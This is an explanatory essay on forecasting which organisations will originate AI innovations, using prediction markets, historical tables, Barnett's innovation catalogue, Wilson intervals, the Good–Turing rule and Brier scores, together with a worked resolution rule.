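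In December 2025, the betting site Polymarket opened *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, a market on the state of the field at the end of March 2026. Within about six weeks, the odds stood at 79% for Google, 10% for xAI, 6% for OpenAI and 4% for Anthropic. Google won a similar market for January (Accrue, *Which company has the best AI model end of January*), but Anthropic won the one for February (Accrue, *Which company has the best AI model end of February*). A March market using a different leaderboard setting later put Anthropic at 98% (Accrue, *Will Anthropic have the top AI model at the end of March*).

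Such odds can be scored with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each company's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong company. If Anthropic also won under the original March rules, the early odds would score 1.57, worse than the 0.91 from giving all 11 listed companies equal odds.

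One bad score doesn't show that the market was unreasonable, because events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. It does show how quickly the lead can change. A fair evaluation would score many markets the same number of days before they close, such as 90. Otherwise, prices from the last few days, when the answer is nearly known, would make the markets look very accurate. Nobody seems to have published such an evaluation for markets on AI companies.

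According to DeFi Rate, a trade site, a Polymarket bet on Anthropic wins if any of the company's models comes first, while Kalshi, a rival, sells contracts on individual models. A Kalshi bet on Claude Opus 5.5 can lose to another Claude model, so Kalshi's prices need to be added up by company before they can predict an organisation's success.

Both sites settle these bets with a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. As with benchmark records, a company can reach the top without a new idea, for example by making its model's answers more pleasant to read. Traders are therefore forecasting which products users will prefer, and a good record at this would not show that they can predict who will invent the next important method.

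### What forecasters would have chosen in 2011, 2016 and 2020

A rough historical test can compare publications, money and reputation. Suppose a forecaster had chosen four organisations by each measure at the end of each year in this table. Nobody seems to have kept such lists at the time, so these are reconstructions. Google includes DeepMind from 2016.

| End of | Publications | Money | Reputation |
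|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft, MIT, Stanford | Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford |
| 2016 | Carnegie Mellon, Google, Microsoft, MIT | Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft | Facebook, Google, OpenAI, Stanford |
| 2020 | Berkeley, Google, MIT, Stanford | Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft | Facebook, Google, OpenAI, Stanford |

The next table covers six well-known advances from the years after each date and shows which lists included at least one of the organisations behind each advance.

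| Advance | Origin | Lists that included it |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Toronto | None |
| Word2vec (represents words as numbers), 2013 | Google | Money |
| Attention for translation, 2014 | Montreal and Jacobs University Bremen | None |
| Generative adversarial networks, 2014 | Montreal | None |
| Adam, 2014 | Amsterdam and Toronto | None |
| Residual connections, 2015 | Microsoft | Publications, money |
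| Transformer, 2017 | Google | All three |
| AdamW, 2017 | Freiburg | None |
| Mixed-precision training, 2017 | Baidu and Nvidia | None |
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | DeepMind and OpenAI | All three |
| BERT, 2018 | Google | All three |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI | Reputation |
| Rotary position embeddings, 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology | None |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | DeepMind | All three |
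| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Google | All three |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Stanford and Buffalo | Publications, reputation |
| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | DeepSeek | None |
| Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, 2024 | OpenAI | Reputation |

Publications and money each caught seven of the 18 advances, and reputation caught eight. If there were 50 serious candidates each time, picking four at random would have caught one or two advances, so all three measures were useful. But none was clearly best, and all three missed the same eight advances.

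Most of the successes came from Google. A forecaster who chose only Google every time would have caught six advances, almost as many as any of the four-name lists. This supports following the largest lab, but it is weak evidence for the measures themselves, because Google scored highly on all of them after 2011.

The result for reputation depends on whose opinion is used to measure it. The 2011 list is based on the general standing of computer science departments, and it included the source of none of the breakthroughs. Using the same four universities throughout would have included only the source of FlashAttention. By 2016, the best-known AI labs owed much of their fame to deep learning, so their reputations already reflected the previous round of successes.

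Choosing the right topic would have helped more in 2011. Someone who already believed in neural networks would probably have picked the groups led by Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. Those three groups would have covered four of the next six advances. But most researchers did not expect neural networks to become the dominant approach, and anyone designing the test today knows that they did.

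The same hindsight affects both tables. The advances are mostly ones that today's language models use, and a list with more work on robotics or images would give different totals. Other reasonable choices of organisation could also change a score by one or two, enough to reorder the three measures.

The AI forecasts that Klavans and colleagues made from 2018 data are closer to a genuine test, because they published them in 2020 and named the leading institution in each of ten areas. Alphabet led three areas, Tsinghua University led two, and Microsoft and four universities led one each. Anyone who used the list to predict future breakthroughs would have been right to follow Alphabet but would have missed OpenAI, which led no area and published GPT-3 that same year.

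## A worked forecast with numbers

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what kind of organisation will originate the next innovation that a leading open model adopts. Barnett's catalogue of innovations in two such models is a good starting point. Barnett did not make this forecast, and the calculations below are new ones based on his table unless the text credits a figure to someone else.

### The base rate for universities

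Barnett labels 7 of the 36 innovations as academic, or 19%. If the next innovation resembles the past ones, there is about a 19% chance that it will come from a university. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion *p* based on *n* cases, shows how rough this figure is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 7 cases out of 36, it runs from 10% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes 36 independent cases. The catalogue lists fill-in-the-middle training twice, once for OpenAI's original paper and once for DeepSeek's later test of it. It also has two entries for multi-token prediction.

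Developers tend to cite their own work, which makes outsiders look less important than they are. Besides DeepSeek's five innovations, the catalogue includes four that Meta developed and used in Llama 3: a change to rotary position embeddings, a way to remove duplicate lines from training data, a set of scaling laws and a method for splitting a model across many chips.

Without those nine, 27 innovations remain. Seven are academic, which raises the universities' share to 26%, with an interval from 13% to 45%. This share is the better starting point for a question about outside innovations. For a question that includes the developer's own work, the full catalogue gives 25% for the developer, 56% for another company and 19% for a university.

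Removing all nine may be slightly too strict, because other developers can adopt some of them. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, cites its developer's own attention method but also the load-balancing method that Barnett credits to DeepSeek. Restoring that one method would lower the universities' share to 25%.

### The chance of an organisation not on the list

The next innovation might also come from an organisation that has none in the catalogue. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this kind of probability while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing rule is

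P(new) = N₁ / N,

where N₁ is the number of organisations that appear exactly once and N is the total number of innovations. To see why it works, imagine removing one innovation at random. The chance that its organisation appears nowhere else in the catalogue is N₁/N, and the rule assumes that the next innovation will behave like the one removed.

Crediting each innovation to one main organisation gives these totals:

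| Organisation | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 6 |
| Meta | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 5 |
| Microsoft | 3 |
| Nvidia | 3 |
| University of Edinburgh | 2 |
| Stanford University | 2 |
| Nine others | 1 each |

The nine organisations that appear once are:

- DeepMind, for the Chinchilla scaling laws;
- OpenAI, where Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) wrote *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*;
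- Graphcore, a British chip company, where Noune, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks*;
- Sea AI Lab in Singapore, where Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) wrote *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, on reducing the time that chips sit idle during training;
- ServiceNow, a software company, for *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022), which addresses a similar problem;
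- Zhuiyi Technology, for rotary position embeddings;
- the University of Freiburg, where Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*;
- the University of California, Berkeley, for *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023), which helps models process very long texts;
- the University of Washington, for a study of training data called DataComp-LM.

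The rule therefore gives 9/36, or 25%. The 95% range is about 7% to 43%, using a standard approximation. All nine innovations came from outside Meta and DeepSeek, so the estimate for outside innovations is 9/27, or 33%.

OpenAI and DeepMind were new to the catalogue but not obscure. Only four of the nine (Graphcore, Sea AI Lab, ServiceNow and Zhuiyi) were companies outside the group of leading AI labs. These four account for 15% of the outside innovations.

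The catalogue's dates allow a rough test of the rule. Of the 14 outside innovations from before 2022, three came from organisations that had appeared only once by then, so the rule would have given a 21% chance that the next would come from a new organisation. Seven of the next 13, or 54%, did. With so few cases, a miss that large could be bad luck. But the rule also depends on the mix of organisations staying the same, and many companies began working on language models in those years. A reasonable forecast is about a 40% chance that the next outside innovation will come from a new organisation, a compromise between the current estimate of 33% and the 54% seen in the test.

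### How disputed affiliations change the numbers

Two papers are particularly hard to classify. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) showed how to halve the memory needed to run a large language model. The team came from the University of Washington, Facebook's AI lab, the company Hugging Face and a French university. Dettmers, the first author, listed the University of Washington as his employer, but according to a footnote he did most of the research as a visitor at Facebook. Barnett labels the work as industry, and the table above lists it under Meta, Facebook's parent company.

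*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents the opposite problem. Barnett labels it academic, but the paper lists 23 institutions, including Apple and Toyota Research Institute. Li and Fang each listed both the University of Washington and Apple as affiliations.

A third choice concerns Google. Cottier and colleagues counted DeepMind separately because it had long operated with considerable independence. The next table shows how each choice changes the forecasts for outside innovations:

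| Choice | University | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Credits used above | 7 of 27 (26%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| *LLM.int8()* to Washington | 8 of 27 (30%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| *DataComp-LM* to Apple | 6 of 27 (22%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Both changes | 7 of 27 (26%) | 10 of 27 (37%) |
| DeepMind as part of Google | 7 of 27 (26%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |

Crediting *LLM.int8()* to Washington raises the estimate for universities but lowers the estimate for new organisations, because Washington would then appear twice. None of these choices changes either forecast by more than four percentage points.

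### Adjusting for compute and secrecy

The base rate describes innovations published up to 2024. Compute needs have risen since then, which should make universities less likely to produce the next innovation. Barnett projects that, if past trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, excluding innovations that need negligible compute. He also projects a median hardware requirement of about 1,000 H100 chips. Few universities could afford that much compute or that many chips.

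Universities' share of the outside innovations in the catalogue has fallen only slightly so far, from four of 14 (29%) before 2022 to three of 13 (23%) from 2022 on. But half of the six outside innovations from 2023 and 2024 used more than 10²³ FLOP. If half of future innovations likewise require large experiments, and universities produce only half as many of those as before, they would produce 5.25 innovations for every 20 from companies, instead of 7. Their share would fall from 26% to 21%.

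A much larger reduction would be hard to justify, because academics can sometimes borrow company hardware. *Ring Attention*, from a Berkeley group, used Google's TPU chips, which Barnett estimates were equivalent to about 400 H100s.

Researchers can also test ideas on small models and predict how they will perform at larger scales. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for this, with initial training runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP. Its formula for predicting a model's error was off by about 1% on average when applied to longer runs of a billion-parameter model. That is accurate enough to identify a large improvement, but perhaps not to rank two good designs, which may differ by less than 1%.

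Wang and colleagues also surveyed papers on language-model design from late 2023 to October 2026. Those written only by university or independent researchers made up about a third of the papers but received less than 10% of the citations. The other papers therefore received, on average, at least 4.5 times as many citations each. This is weak grounds for a forecast below 21%, because citations measure attention rather than adoption. The survey's definition of academic work is also stricter than Barnett's and would exclude *DataComp-LM*.

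Secrecy should have the opposite effect, because a developer can't adopt a method that another company keeps hidden. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI produced eight of the 20 outside innovations that came from companies. If they now publish half as many, the companies' total falls to 16 and the universities' share rises to 5.25/21.25, or 25%. The share would stay the same if other groups rediscovered the hidden methods in proportion to their usual output.

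The two adjustments nearly cancel out. Both depend on guesses that output will halve, so a forecaster should also try each one alone. Adjusting only for compute gives 21%, and adjusting only for secrecy gives 30%. That range is much narrower than the original interval of 13% to 45%, so the small number of past cases adds more uncertainty than either adjustment. The final forecast is a 25% chance of a university and a 75% chance of a company.

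### Forecasting a rare, very large advance

The same methods give little guidance about an advance as important as the Transformer. The two largest advances that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, came from Google and from DeepMind, which Google already owned. Google's record is two out of two, but the 95% interval for its true share of such advances runs from 16% to 100%, because a company with a 16% share would produce both advances 2.5% of the time.

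The Good–Turing rule fails here because its estimate depends on whether DeepMind counts as part of Google. If it does, no organisation appears exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new organisation is 0%. If it counts separately, both organisations appear once and the estimate is 100%.

A forecaster could add information from ordinary innovations. Google and DeepMind produced five of the other 25 outside innovations, or 20%. If this record is worth as much as four cases of very large advances, the forecast for Google is

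(0.2 × 4 + 2) / (4 + 2) ≈ 47%.

If it is worth 20 cases, the forecast falls to 27%. The data don't determine which weight is right, so the forecast depends mainly on the weight the forecaster assumes.

Timing is just as uncertain. If large advances arrive at random and at a steady rate, the two in the 12 years from 2012 to 2023 suggest a 39% chance of at least one in any three-year period. Across the 95% interval for that rate, the chance ranges from 6% to 84%.

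The count of two large advances may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a factor of 3,360, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. That is more than the 3.7 they attribute to the Chinchilla rules, so they may have missed a third large advance. But they also cite an argument that the earlier estimate was about ten times too high, in which case there may be nothing left to explain.

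### Writing a resolution rule

Even for open-weight models, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) points out that most developers don't fully disclose their training data and methods. The rule that settles this forecast should therefore cover only innovations that a developer has documented. It could read:

1. Eligible models are open-weight language models released in 2027 with a technical report. They must rank among the top five open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index within 30 days of release.
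2. The report must say that the model uses the innovation, and must cite its original paper or post.
3. The innovation must not appear in Barnett's catalogue or in the technical reports of the five highest-ranked open-weight models on December 31, 2026.
4. None of the people who introduced the innovation worked for the model's developer at the time.
5. The first eligible model to adopt such an innovation settles the question. If it adopts several, the most recently published one counts.
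6. The innovation belongs to the sector where its first author did most of the work, if the paper says so. Otherwise, it belongs to the sector of the first employer listed for that author.
7. If no innovation qualifies by the end of 2027, the question is void.

The second condition is stricter than Barnett's approach, since he also included cited work that only inspired a change. Under the sixth, *LLM.int8()* would count as company work and *DataComp-LM* as university work, as they did in Barnett's classification.

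Before using the rule, it helps to try it on a case outside the catalogue. Wang and colleagues report that three of every four layers in Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, use a design called Gated DeltaNet. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia introduced the design, so judges would have to check where the first author did the work. Two people should apply the rule separately to several such cases and rewrite any condition on which they disagree.

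### Scoring the forecast

If a company originates the innovation, the forecast of 25% for a university and 75% for a company has a Brier score of

(0.25 − 0)² + (0.75 − 1)² = 0.125.

If a university does, the score is 1.125. Lower scores are better, and the table compares this forecast with two others:

| Forecast for a university | Score if a company | Score if a university | Average if the true chance is 25% |
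|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.455 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A forecaster who said 5% would probably score best on a single question, because the answer is more likely to be a company. But over many questions, the 25% forecast would score best if 25% is the true chance.

A forecast that is wrong by an amount *d* adds 2*d*² to the expected score. If *LLM.int8()* belongs to Washington, changing the forecast from 26% to 30% improves the expected score by only about 0.003. Forecasters should therefore spend little time on such disputes and more on avoiding large errors.

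The catalogue also allows a rough test of the base rate. Someone who used the 14 outside innovations from before 2022 would have given universities a 29% chance of producing each of the next 13. That forecast would have had an average Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), compared with 0.50 for giving universities and companies equal odds and 0.46 for always being certain of a company. The Good–Turing forecast, which gave a 21% chance that each innovation would come from a new organisation, would have averaged 0.71, worse than equal odds. Neither test is a true forecast, because Barnett compiled his list in 2025 from models released in 2024.

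### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using universities' share of papers as the base rate | The forecast is close to 68%, their share of AI papers in 2024, although they produced only 26% of the outside innovations. |
| Giving one university the probability for all of them | A single university gets 25%, although Stanford and Edinburgh, the most successful in the catalogue, each produced only 7% of the outside innovations. |
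| Adjusting in only one direction | Every adjustment moves the forecast towards the answer the forecaster already expected. |
| Treating a new organisation as an unknown one | The forecaster's examples are all small start-ups, and a first entry from a famous lab comes as a surprise. |
| Giving a precise probability for a very rare advance | The answer changes completely when one past case moves to a different organisation. |
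| Settling the rule after the result | There is no dated copy of the rule from before the result, or the judges disagree about who won. |
| Ranking forecasters on one question | The most confident forecaster comes first, then falls behind after a single surprise. |
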